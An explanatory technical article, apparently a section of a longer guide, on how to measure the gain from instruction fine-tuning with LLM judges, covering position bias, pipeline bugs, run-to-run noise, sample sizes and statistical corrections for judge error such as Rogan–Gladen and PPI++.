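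Reference answers need checking too. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. When they deliberately gave judges wrong references, the judges rejected many correct answers. This would usually lower the tuned model's score more than the baseline's, because the tuned model gives more correct answers.

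*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.919 with a reference answer in the prompt and 0.645 with neither a reference nor background knowledge. These figures correspond to a Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) of 0.84 and 0.29. If J were the same for the baseline and the fine-tuned model, a true gain of 40 points would appear as 34 points with the reference and 12 without. Part of the reference's advantage comes from the test's design, because a correct answer repeated the reference.

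A reference answer helps less when many answers would be acceptable. In a separate test on 310 summaries, the judge marked correct sentences as errors more often when it was given a reference, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. For a travel blog post, a list of requirements is therefore safer than a single reference answer.

Even a correct reference may not determine a judge's verdict if the judge learned something different in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges with references in which the right name had been replaced with a wrong one. The judges often disregarded the reference and relied on their training. The test was artificial and used false references, but a judge that had learned something false could disregard a true reference in the same way.

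### Verdicts that follow position

In a pairwise comparison, a weak baseline can also win because of the order in which the answers appear. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip as a pair of answers for which the judge's preference changes when the two swap places. Each answer in such a pair wins once, no matter how bad one of them is.

Suppose that the judge picks by position in a share b of pairs and chooses correctly in the rest. If the baseline's true win rate is W, its average over both orders is

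$$W_{\text{judged}} = (1-b)W + \frac{b}{2}$$

When b is 30%, a true win rate of 5% for the baseline is measured as 0.035 + 0.15, or 18.5%. The tuned model should win 19 comparisons for each loss, but it appears to win only 4.4. This calculation is the pass-rate equation with sensitivity and specificity both equal to 0.85.

Always showing the answers in the same order could be worse. If the judge always picks the first answer when it decides by position, the baseline wins 33.5% of comparisons when its answer comes first and 3.5% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders, or randomising them, removes the advantage of either position, but the baseline still wins half of the comparisons that the judge decides by position.

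The size of b depends heavily on the judge and the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues compared summaries of 200 science articles by four models, after controlling their length. When the judges had to choose a winner, the share of pairs for which they picked the same position in both orders ranged from 24% (gpt-oss-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). The favoured position was usually the one next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when it came after them.

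Other studies confirm that the direction of the bias varies. On another set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs for which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. Haiku chose the second position both times in 794 of these pairs and the first position both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for the second position, while GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred the second. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 general questions. That result is less certain, because Yagubyan randomised the order between trials and the paper doesn't clearly separate a preference for the first position from a preference for one of the two answers. Researchers should measure the bias with the exact judge and template used in their comparison.

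The answers in these studies were mostly close in quality, and Zarei and colleagues think judges fall back on position when they can't detect a clear difference. If so, the bias should be smaller when one answer is plainly bad. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) offers some support. Its two judges compared a model with a weaker one from the same family, and each judge picked the same overall winner in all ten runs, whichever model's answers came first. The win rate could still be distorted, because many individual verdicts can change without changing the overall winner. A b of 30% would probably be high for a recent judge comparing gibberish with a proper answer, but it is plausible when a well-prompted baseline writes competent answers or when both models fail.

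Letting the judge call a tie helps it avoid arbitrary choices. Zarei and colleagues combined this option with a prompt that made the judge assess each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut the number of pairs with inconsistent verdicts by 44–65%. But a tie counts as half a win for the baseline, as do two opposite verdicts, so the baseline's win rate may hardly change even when the judge becomes more consistent. Wins, losses and ties are therefore worth reporting separately.

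Ties matter because a win may reflect a very small difference in quality, or none. In Yagubyan's study, the judges' separate scores for the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the same judges usually named a winner when asked to choose.

A judge that scores answers one at a time can't favor an answer for appearing before or after another, but the order of other items in the prompt can still affect its scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the items in a scoring rubric changed the scores. Even with gpt-oss-120b, the least biased judge tested, reordering changed the top-ranked answer in 21–38% of cases.

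### When the judge sees the wrong thing

Faults in the evaluation scripts can make an untrained baseline score well, even with a perfect judge. The most basic fault is loading the wrong checkpoint, so that both sets of answers come from the same model. With greedy decoding, the two sets should then be almost identical, and the win rate should be close to 50%.

A win rate near 50% can also come from a scripting error. A script that shuffles the two answers must later translate "A" and "B" back into model names. If this step fails, each model gets about half the wins, even if the judge made no errors. Counting unreadable verdicts as ties also moves the win rate toward 50%, but by less. If 20% of verdicts are unreadable, a true win rate of 5% becomes 14%.

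The text sent to the judge can also be wrong. A base model often gets a prompt with several good worked examples. If the script passes on the whole text instead of only the continuation, the judge reads those examples as part of the base model's answer. The tuned model may also answer badly if its chat template is missing, which makes the baseline look strong by comparison even though the baseline's own answers haven't changed.

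The evaluation also needs a rule for missing answers. In the German law benchmark, only 21 of 2,592 essays were empty, cut short or lost to an error, but 12 of these came from one small model, Phi-4-mini, and made up 15% of its essays. Such failures are likely to be more common for a weak baseline. Suppose a base model answers 60 of 100 prompts and the judge accepts 30 of its answers. Its pass rate is 30% if the missing answers count as failures, but 50% if the scoring script leaves them out.

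### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first in this sequence, and several of them can find the cause without any new human labels.

1. **Read the answers.** Take about 50 prompts at random, plus some on which the baseline won, and read exactly what the judge received, without the models' names. If the baseline's answers are good, its score may be right. If they are plainly bad, the judge or the bookkeeping is at fault. If they contain worked examples, invented turns or another model's text, look for a fault in the pipeline.

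2. **Check the templates and checkpoints.** Print one complete prompt for each model, confirm which weights the script loaded, and count identical, empty and truncated outputs. Count the verdicts that the script couldn't read, and follow a few readable ones by hand from the judge's reply to the final table. Rerun the comparison after fixing any fault, since a corrected prompt may change the answers.

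3. **Swap the order.** Judge every pair both ways, and report how often the judge picked the same position twice. Look at the flipped pairs separately. If people can easily choose between the answers, the judge is missing real differences. If they can't, the baseline may be close to the tuned model on those prompts.

4. **Insert empty and shuffled answers.** Measure the judge's floor with an empty reply, a stock reply such as "Sure", and the tuned model's answers matched with the wrong prompts. The share that the judge passes is an estimate of 1 − q₀ for that kind of bad answer. A high share is enough to reject the judge or its prompt. A low share is less conclusive, because irrelevant answers are easier to spot than plausible errors.

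5. **Add references.** Where a question has a definite answer, give the judge a reference that a person has checked, and judge both models again. If the baseline's score falls much more than the tuned model's, the judge was probably accepting its wrong answers. Check some of the changed verdicts, because a reference can also make a judge reject a good answer that takes a different approach.

6. **Obtain human labels.** Have people mark random samples of both models' answers without knowing the source, using the same written rules as the judge. If they accept the baseline's answers about as often as the judge does, and mostly the same ones, the baseline is good. If they accept far fewer, the judge is wrong. Calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, because one shared pair of error rates could hide the difference that made the baseline look strong. The same labels can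 later be used to correct the judged gain.

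## How much of a judged gain is noise?

Even with a sound pipeline and a judge that makes no systematic errors, a second measurement of the same gain would give a slightly different number. Different prompts would suit one model better or worse. The judge usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may give the same answer a different score. In fine-tuning, a seed (the number that starts a random number generator) determines the order of the examples, so a different seed produces a different tuned model. The number of epochs, or passes through the training data, isn't random, but if the researcher chose it arbitrarily, its effect on the gain is arbitrary too.

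### The standard error of a paired difference

The standard error estimates how far an average over a sample of prompts is likely to be from the average over all prompts of the same kind. Both models answer the same prompts, so the calculation starts from the differences. Write d for the tuned model's score minus the baseline's on prompt i, and D for the mean of these differences over n prompts. Then

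$$\text{SE}(D) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - D)^2$$

and a 95% interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below D to 1.96 above it.

Suppose the tuned model scores an average of 10 points higher than the baseline on a 100-point scale, over 100 prompts, and the differences on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 40. The standard error is then 4 points, and the 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 17.8. If a researcher instead treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, and each set also has a standard deviation of 40, the standard error is 5.7 and the interval runs from −1.1 to 21.1, so the gain no longer looks reliable. Pairing the scores by prompt helps because a hard prompt tends to lower both, and subtracting one from the other removes the part they share. It helps less when the baseline fails on nearly every prompt, since its scores hardly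 vary.

The same formula works for a direct win rate, with the verdicts of 1, ½ and 0 in place of the differences. It assumes that the prompts are independent, so on MT-Bench a researcher should first average the scores for each question and its follow-up, which makes n 80 instead of 160. Two verdicts on the same pair of answers, one in each order, also count as one observation.

This standard error measures uncertainty from the choice of prompts and from any judge randomness that varies from prompt to prompt. It leaves out uncertainty from the fine-tuning run, the training settings and the choice of judge, because these are the same for every prompt. It also leaves out systematic judge error, which doesn't shrink as the number of prompts grows.

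### One engineer's repeated measurements

Giles Thomas's blog posts from 2026 show how large some of the missing parts can be. Thomas, a software engineer, trained a series of base models with the GPT-2 architecture and about 163 million parameters, and compared them with OpenAI's original GPT-2 weights. Thomas repeated several steps of the same evaluation, which few comparisons do. However, this is one engineer's work on models that are tiny by current standards, and Thomas didn't design it to study noise.

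Each model is instruction fine-tuned on part of the Alpaca dataset and then answers 110 test prompts. A judge compares each answer with a reference answer and scores it from 0 to 100. At first, GPT-5.1 scored each answer in a separate call. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 30* (Thomas, January 2026) explains why this seemed unreliable. One model had named Sarah Palin as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. The judge usually gave this answer 0, but sometimes gave it a few points because Palin is at least a real person. Two models with the same wrong answer could therefore get different scores.

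Thomas switched to joint scoring and shuffled the order of the answers in each call. GPT-2 small's score fell from 22.98 to 16.66, while the larger GPT-2 medium's rose from 38.53 to 39.64. Thomas had also fine-tuned the models again and collected new answers, so GPT-2 small's fall may not be due to the new format alone. Later scores, from Thomas's *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* and a series of posts in the summer, help to separate the effect of the new format from that of the repeated fine-tuning and new answers.

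| GPT-2 small's answers | Scoring | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning run | Separate | GPT-5.1 | 22.98 |
| Second run | Joint, 9 models | GPT-5.1 | 16.66 |
| Same answers as the row above | Joint, 13 models | GPT-5.4 | 19.27, 19.37, 18.36 |
| New run | Joint, 13 models | GPT-5.4 | 24.93 |
| New run, always four epochs | Joint, 13 models | GPT-5.4 | 25.70 |
| New run, always seven epochs | Joint, 13 models | GPT-5.4 | 24.87 |
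| New run, after a bug fix | Joint, 16 models | GPT-5.5 | 26.11 |
| Same answers as the row above | Joint, 18 models | GPT-5.5 | 25.66 |

All the scores below 20 come from a single set of answers. Every other fine-tuning run scored between about 23 and 26, whether the judge used separate or joint scoring. The fall to 16.66 therefore most likely came from an unlucky fine-tuning run, although the new format may have contributed.

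The judge's own randomness was much smaller than the variation between fine-tuning runs. When GPT-5.4 scored the same answers three times, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Across the four fine-tuning runs it judged, the standard deviation was about 3.1, using the average of the three scores for the first run. The second figure is rough because there were only four runs and they differed in the number of epochs. But the number of epochs seems to have mattered little for this model, since four and seven gave nearly the same score.

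Some of the judge's randomness also cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. All 13 models got their lowest score in the third judging run. This would make sense if the judge is sometimes stricter with a whole call, because each call contains an answer from every model. But GPT-2 medium's lead over GPT-2 small still ranged from 22.5 to 24.2 points across the three runs.

Thomas's experiment on whether more pretraining would help provided a second test of the judge. Two new models trained on twice as much text as usual, one on new text and the other on the same text twice. They scored 1.22 and 0.92 points more than the most similar earlier model. When the judge scored the same answers again, the leads were 0.15 and 1.15, reversing the order of the two new models. Thomas concluded that the improvement was almost certainly noise, following a rule of thumb that differences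 of less than a point or two are meaningless.

That rule is sensible for judge noise but too lenient for comparing models. Judging the same answers again doesn't show how much the scores would change with another fine-tuning run or different prompts. If the standard deviation between runs is 3.1 points, the difference between two equally good models with one run each has a standard deviation of 4.4 points. A four-point lead could then easily be due to chance, even if the judge always gave the same answer the same score.

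Joint scores can also shift when the other models in the batch change, as Vicuna's total did in 2023. Adding the two new models changed none of the 16 old scores by more than 0.6 points, but they were similar to the existing models, and a much stronger or weaker model might have had a larger effect. The judge should therefore always score the untrained baseline and the tuned model in the same call, and the rest of the batch should stay the same across experiments.

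### Twins and exact copies

Two of Thomas's models started from the same weights and had the same training configuration, but one trained on a single graphics card and the other on eight, with the batches put together differently. The single-card model scored 18.65, third of the 13, and the eight-card model scored 11.91, the lowest. In a second, similar pair, the single-card model scored lower, 13.36 against 17.10, so the hardware alone doesn't explain the gaps.

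When all four models were fine-tuned again, the second pair scored 13.61 and 13.57, so its earlier gap probably came from the fine-tuning. The first pair scored 16.97 and 10.40, and the same model stayed ahead in every later test. Something about the two base models must have differed, even though their prediction losses were close. This kind of variation doesn't affect a tuned model's gain over its own base model, because both have the same pretraining, but a claim about how much instruction fine-tuning helps models of a certain type needs more than one base model.

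Repeating a training run with the same seed doesn't always reveal the noise. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, compared two models trained with the same seed and data, on different machines and more than a month apart, and found that their weights were identical to the last bit. If a researcher reruns fine-tuning this way and gets the same score, that shows the code is reproducible, but measuring how much the score depends on luck requires a different seed.

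None of these experiments measures a judged gain over an untrained baseline. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas wants to learn why OpenAI's models follow instructions better after the same kind of fine-tuning, and every model in the table was fine-tuned for two to seven epochs. The repaired evaluation and the test of longer pretraining don't add a run without fine-tuning either. Part four of the series turns to how much dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) to use in fine-tuning. The missing run would take little effort, since it only requires collecting 110 answers from the base model without fine-tuning it.

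### A checkpoint that the script never restored

Thomas's script was supposed to fine-tune each model until its validation loss began to rise, then restore the weights from the previous epoch. But it saved references to the model's live parameters instead of a copy, so the saved weights changed as training continued. Restoring them did nothing, and the test answers came from the epoch in which the loss had risen. Thomas learned of the mistake from ChatGPT, which he was using to check a draft post.

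After the repair, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 small still ranked first and second, but the order below them changed a lot. Of the 16 models, one rose from 11th to 3rd, another rose from 15th to 8th, and another fell from 6th to 11th.

The bug can't explain all of these changes. Thomas also enlarged the validation set from the first five batches to all of them, which can change when training stops. The two models whose scores rose may have had the wrong dropout setting in the earlier test. Every model was also fine-tuned again, which had already changed GPT-2 small's score by six points with the same code. Three models lost between 4.1 and 4.8 points, although their recorded number of epochs was the same as before. Thomas suspects that the extra epoch had been helping them, but a less lucky run could also have lowered their scores.

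The script would have caught the bug if it had measured the validation loss again after restoring the checkpoint and compared it with the value recorded when the checkpoint was saved. Averaging over more prompts or judging runs would not have helped, because all of them would have used the wrong weights.

### Settings that reverse a conclusion

Thomas's changes in the number of epochs had little effect on GPT-2 small, but training settings can matter far more. In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) asked whether changing these settings could reverse Zhao and colleagues' finding that the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses are better training data than LIMA. They tried two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of epochs, which made 16 combinations. For each combination, they trained Llama-2-7B separately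 on the two datasets and had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers on three sets of prompts.

At least five of the 16 combinations would have let a researcher report that the long Alpaca responses were better, and at least two would have supported the opposite claim. A researcher who tried only one combination would have had no sign that the result depended on that choice.

Earlier studies used very different training settings with little justification. Moon and colleagues list ten that trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 examples. Seven used three epochs, one used eight and two used 15, and the batch size ranged from 8 to 128. In their own tests, three epochs produced much worse models than 15. With 1,000 examples and batches of 256, the largest size they recommend, the model's weights are updated only 12 times in three epochs, compared with 60 times in 15. A small judged gain may therefore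 mean that the model was trained too briefly to learn much from the data.

In their comparisons, the choice of settings had a large effect. With the same base model and the same LIMA data, the model from the first combination of settings beat the model from the twelfth on 146 of 180 prompts, tied on 7 and lost on 27. The win rate was 83.1%, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain the gap. Settings that work well with one base model also don't always work well with another. On the long Alpaca responses, the first combination beat the second by 121 wins to 52 with Llama-2-7B, but lost by 58 to 111 with Mistral-7B.

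Moon and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds, so some of the reversals may come from random variation between fine-tuning runs rather than from the settings. Agreement between the three sets of prompts doesn't rule this out, because all three tested the same pair of trained models. The choice of judge also added variation, as GPT-4o-mini's results correlated with GPT-4o's at only 0.559.

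They recommend trying several settings and reporting each dataset at its best one. By that standard, they consider the long Alpaca responses arguably better after all, as the original study had found. This avoids comparing half-trained models, but it has the same upward bias as keeping the better of two prompts. If 16 settings were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 5.3 points better than it was. The untrained baseline is not chosen as the best of several settings, so all 5.3 points would be counted as gain. The remedy is again to choose on separate prompts, but here the researcher should also fine-tune again with a new seed before the final test.

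### More prompts or more training runs?

The standard error can include the fine-tuning run if there are several runs to measure. Suppose that R runs with different seeds all answer the same n prompts, and let D be the average gain over the runs. Roughly,

$$\text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n}}$$

The first σ is the standard deviation of the gain across runs, and the second is the standard deviation of the differences across prompts. The baseline needs no repeat runs because it has no fine-tuning seed.

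Suppose the variation between prompts is 40 points, as in the first example, and the variation between runs is 3 points, close to the figure for GPT-2 small. With one run and 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 points, compared with 4 from the prompts alone. Raising the number of prompts to 10,000 only reduces it to 3.03, because the single run still contributes 3 points. Four runs and 400 prompts reduce it to 2.5. Larger models may vary less between runs than Thomas's did, so researchers should measure this variation for their own model, though even four runs give only a rough estimate of it.

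Whether to include the first term depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether to release a particular tuned model only needs to know how good that model is, and any luck in its training is a real part of its quality. But a claim that a dataset or training method produces a certain gain must also hold for other seeds.

### How many prompts are enough?

The number of prompts needed to detect a gain depends mainly on its size. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated this number for a sign test, which ignores ties and checks whether one model wins more than half of the remaining comparisons. They allowed a 5% chance of declaring a winner when the models are equal and required an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

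| Win rate in decisive comparisons | Decisive comparisons needed | Prompts, if 61% are informative | Prompts, if 45% are informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

A standard approximation reproduces the second column. If p is the true win rate,

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

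where 1.645 comes from the 5% limit and 0.842 from the 80% requirement. The lead over 50% is in the denominator and the whole fraction is squared, so halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

The last two columns apply when two models are each compared with an anchor instead of with each other. Their values are the second column divided by the informativeness of the best and worst anchors, because a prompt on which both models get the same verdict doesn't help to separate them. Arena-Hard-v2.0 (750 prompts) and AlpacaEval (805 prompts) are both too small to detect a 55% win rate reliably through an anchor. Counting how clearly each model won or lost reduced the number of prompts needed with an average anchor from 1,143 to 930.

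Direct comparison loses far fewer prompts to ties. When Moon and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B models trained with different settings, GPT-4o called a tie on 5 to 14 of the 180 prompts. At that rate, 617 decisive verdicts would take about 635 to 670 prompts.

A typical gain over a weak base model takes far fewer prompts to detect. If the tuned model really wins 95% of decisive comparisons, eight prompts are enough to meet the same two requirements, provided that a gain is declared only when the tuned model wins at least seven. (The approximation gives five prompts, but it is unreliable for such small numbers.) The eight prompts would still have to be a fair sample of the requests that matter.

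Measuring the size of that gain takes more prompts than detecting it. If the tuned model wins 95 of 100 comparisons, a 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 89% to 98%. This corresponds to odds of winning from about 8 to 1 to about 45 to 1, so a second tuned model with 97 wins would not be clearly better.

Detecting a gain takes more comparisons when the baseline is good. A base model with well-chosen examples in its prompt might win 45% of decisive comparisons against its tuned version, and a researcher would then need 617 decisive comparisons to detect the gain from tuning.

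## How can judge error be corrected?

Using more prompts doesn't remove a judge's systematic errors. To correct for them, a researcher first has to measure them with a calibration set. This is a sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked.

Researchers often use such labels only to check that the judge agrees with people, and then rely on its scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows how this can fail. Arawjo averaged the scores that six language models gave to 860 essays by students learning English. On a random sample of 120 essays, these averages agreed with trained raters' scores at a weighted κ of 0.66, usually called "substantial" agreement. Across all 860 essays, the judges' scores differed significantly between the four essay topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). The judges' main error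 was scoring one topic too high. Similarly, a judge that is more generous to base-model answers than to tuned ones understates the gain from fine-tuning.

In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9. One likely reason is that a poor judge's random errors hide its systematic ones, while a more consistent judge makes a small bias look like a real difference.

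### Building the calibration set

The safest design is to draw prompts at random from the test and have people mark both models' answers to each one. If the researcher picks prompts because they are hard or interesting, the judge's error rates on them may differ from those on the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled answers per model and treats 15 as the minimum. Even 30 is a small sample for estimating error rates on a weak baseline. If 10% of the base model's answers are good, a sample of 30 contains about three good ones, and the estimate of sensitivity depends on those three.

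The researcher should finish adjusting the judge's prompt on other data before collecting labels for the calibration set. Otherwise, the judge will look more accurate on the calibration set than it is elsewhere.

The labelled set needs answers from both models because a judge may catch a base model's typical failures, such as drifting into a new question, less often than a tuned model's confident factual errors. In a pairwise comparison, each labelled item already contains one answer from each model, but the judge's error rates measured on these items apply only to that pair.

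### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It takes the equation for the judged pass rate and solves it for the true share of good answers:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here p is the judged pass rate, q₀ is the specificity, q₁ is the sensitivity, and the denominator is Youden's J. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passed 27% of the base model's answers and 55% of the tuned model's. The corrected rates are (0.27 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or 10%, and (0.55 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or 50%. These are the true rates, so the correction raises the estimated gain from 28 points to the true 40.

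The calculation fails if the judge's specificity on the base model's answers is 0.55 rather than 0.8. The judge then passes 49.5% of those answers. If the researcher still uses 0.8, the base model's corrected rate is (0.495 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or about 42%, and the true 40-point gain appears to be about 8 points. Using 0.55 for the base model gives (0.495 + 0.55 − 1)/0.45, which is the correct 10%.

Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates divides the raw gain by J. This correction therefore can't recover a gain that unequal error rates have hidden, and it enlarges a gain that has the wrong sign. For example, if the judge's specificity on the base model's answers were 0.45, the raw gain would be −3.5 points and the corrected gain −5.

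Fiedler derives the bias that comes from correcting one model with another model's error rates:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J_{\text{borrowed}}}$$

Each Δ is the model's own rate minus the borrowed one. For a weak baseline θ is small, so the difference in specificity gets nearly all the weight. In the example this difference is −0.25, so the base model's rate came out too high by 0.9 × 0.25/0.7, or 32 points.

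### Intervals, and the assumption behind them

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which first appeared in November 2025, recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator for language-model judges and add a confidence interval. The interval comes from the approximate variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

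where n is the number of answers that only the judge marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. More judging reduces only the first term. The other two shrink only with more human labels, and a low J inflates all three.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged and 200 labelled answers. Their 95% intervals contained the true share of good answers about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except when the true share was near one of the few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

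These results assume that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, and so has the same error rates in the calibration set and the test. Under this assumption, the two sets can contain different shares of good answers. In simulations where 50% of the test answers were good, the estimator stayed unbiased with 25% to 75% good answers in the calibration set. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could break the assumption, and they suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers. Instruction fine-tuning changes both length and style, so the assumption is especially doubtful when labels on a tuned model's answers are used to correct its baseline's score.

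They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes for six models from 2023, including the base LLaMA-13B and its tuned version Vicuna-13B, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. With 10% of the votes as calibration labels, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and the intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits. However, they estimated the judge's error rates for each model from that model's own comparisons, so the test doesn't show whether labels for one model can be used to correct another's score. The intervals were also wide, at 27 percentage points for LLaMA-13B and 18 for Vicuna-13B.

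Correcting a good judge with too few labels can make its rankings less accurate. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked the six models correctly in 86% of splits, but the corrected verdicts did so in only 46%. When the researchers used 40% of the votes for calibration, the corrected verdicts gave the right order in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw ones.

A researcher with human labels can also ignore the judge and use the share of labelled answers that people accepted. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a lower variance than this share. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited judging and a model with 50% good answers. For a baseline with 10% good answers, their formula requires about 93%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena comparisons with Alpaca-13B was accurate enough, although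 Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference starts with the human labels and uses the judge to refine them. Its later version, PPI++, estimates each model's share of good answers as

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{cal}})$$

The first term is the share of labelled answers that people accepted. The bracket is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers minus its pass rate on the labelled ones. If the judge passes a smaller share of the unlabelled answers, the labelled ones were probably a little better than usual, so the estimate moves down.

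The weight λ controls how far it moves. With m labelled and n unlabelled answers, the best value is

$$\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J}{p(1-p)}$$

Suppose people mark 200 of the base model's answers, and the judge marks those and another 800. People accept 12% of the 200, while the judge passes 52% of the 200 and 49% of the 800. If the judge's specificity is 0.55, λ is about 0.13, so the estimate is 12% − 0.13 × (52% − 49%), or 11.6%. The judge's leniency hardly affects the estimate, because it raises both pass rates and cancels in the subtraction.

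PPI++ also works better than Rogan–Gladen when the judge is weak. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the PPI++ estimate approaches the one from human labels alone. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so its errors grow without limit. But PPI++ has this advantage only when the human labels are for the tested model's own outputs. Fiedler shows that correcting one model's results with labels for another's forces λ to equal 1/J, which makes PPI++ identical to Rogan–Gladen.

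Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that even the original version, with λ fixed at 1, has a lower variance in large samples than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using about 41 to 49 labels per pair. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The labels alone would give intervals of roughly 24 to 26 points, so the judges in this test, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added no precision.

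### A difference with the wrong sign

Fiedler compared the methods in simulations where two models truly differed by 5 points. The judge had a J of 0.3 for one model and an equal or higher J for the other. When the gap in J reached 0.3, Rogan–Gladen with shared labels was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with labels for each model stayed fairly stable throughout.

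The MMLU-Pro test described earlier shows the same problem with real answers. The judges read Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right option. The answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and estimated the shared version's error rates from Qwen's answers alone. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

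| Subject and judge | True | Raw verdicts | Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | PPI++, labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.3 |
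| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |

In mathematics, J was moderate for both models and the 95% interval for the difference in J included zero, so there was little sign that the shared correction would be misleading. But the corrected results still favoured Qwen, with intervals that excluded the true difference, which was almost zero.

In biology, J differed between the two models mainly because of sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Dividing that −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 gave −33 points, with an interval from −49 to −19. Using separate error rates for each model widened the interval to between −64 and +53, which includes the true difference but is too wide to tell which model was ahead.

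PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but overestimated the lead, and its interval of 9.0 to 19.5 points also missed the true value. The study split the questions at random only once. With such a weak judge, PPI++ depends almost entirely on the labelled answers, so the calibration questions may have suited Gemma better than the test questions did.

The raw difference between the two models' pass rates in law was almost exactly right, but only by luck. Mistral Large passed about 70% of each model's answers when only about a third were correct, and these errors cancelled when one rate was subtracted from the other. A plausible gain is therefore not evidence that the judge is accurate.

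### What the labels cost

Labelling both models' answers takes twice as much annotation as labelling one model's. The next table compares the options for the judge whose specificity is 0.8 on the tuned model's answers and 0.55 on the base model's. There are 1,000 prompts, and people mark answers to 200 of them. The figures are what each method would give on average, and the intervals treat the two models' answers as independent.

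| Method | Human labels | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 0 | 5.5 | 1 to 10 |
| Rogan–Gladen, tuned model's labels only | 200 | 7.9 | 1 to 15 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | 400 | 40 | 21 to 59 |
| Human labels alone | 400 | 40 | 32 to 48 |
| PPI++, labels for each model | 400 | 40 | 33 to 47 |

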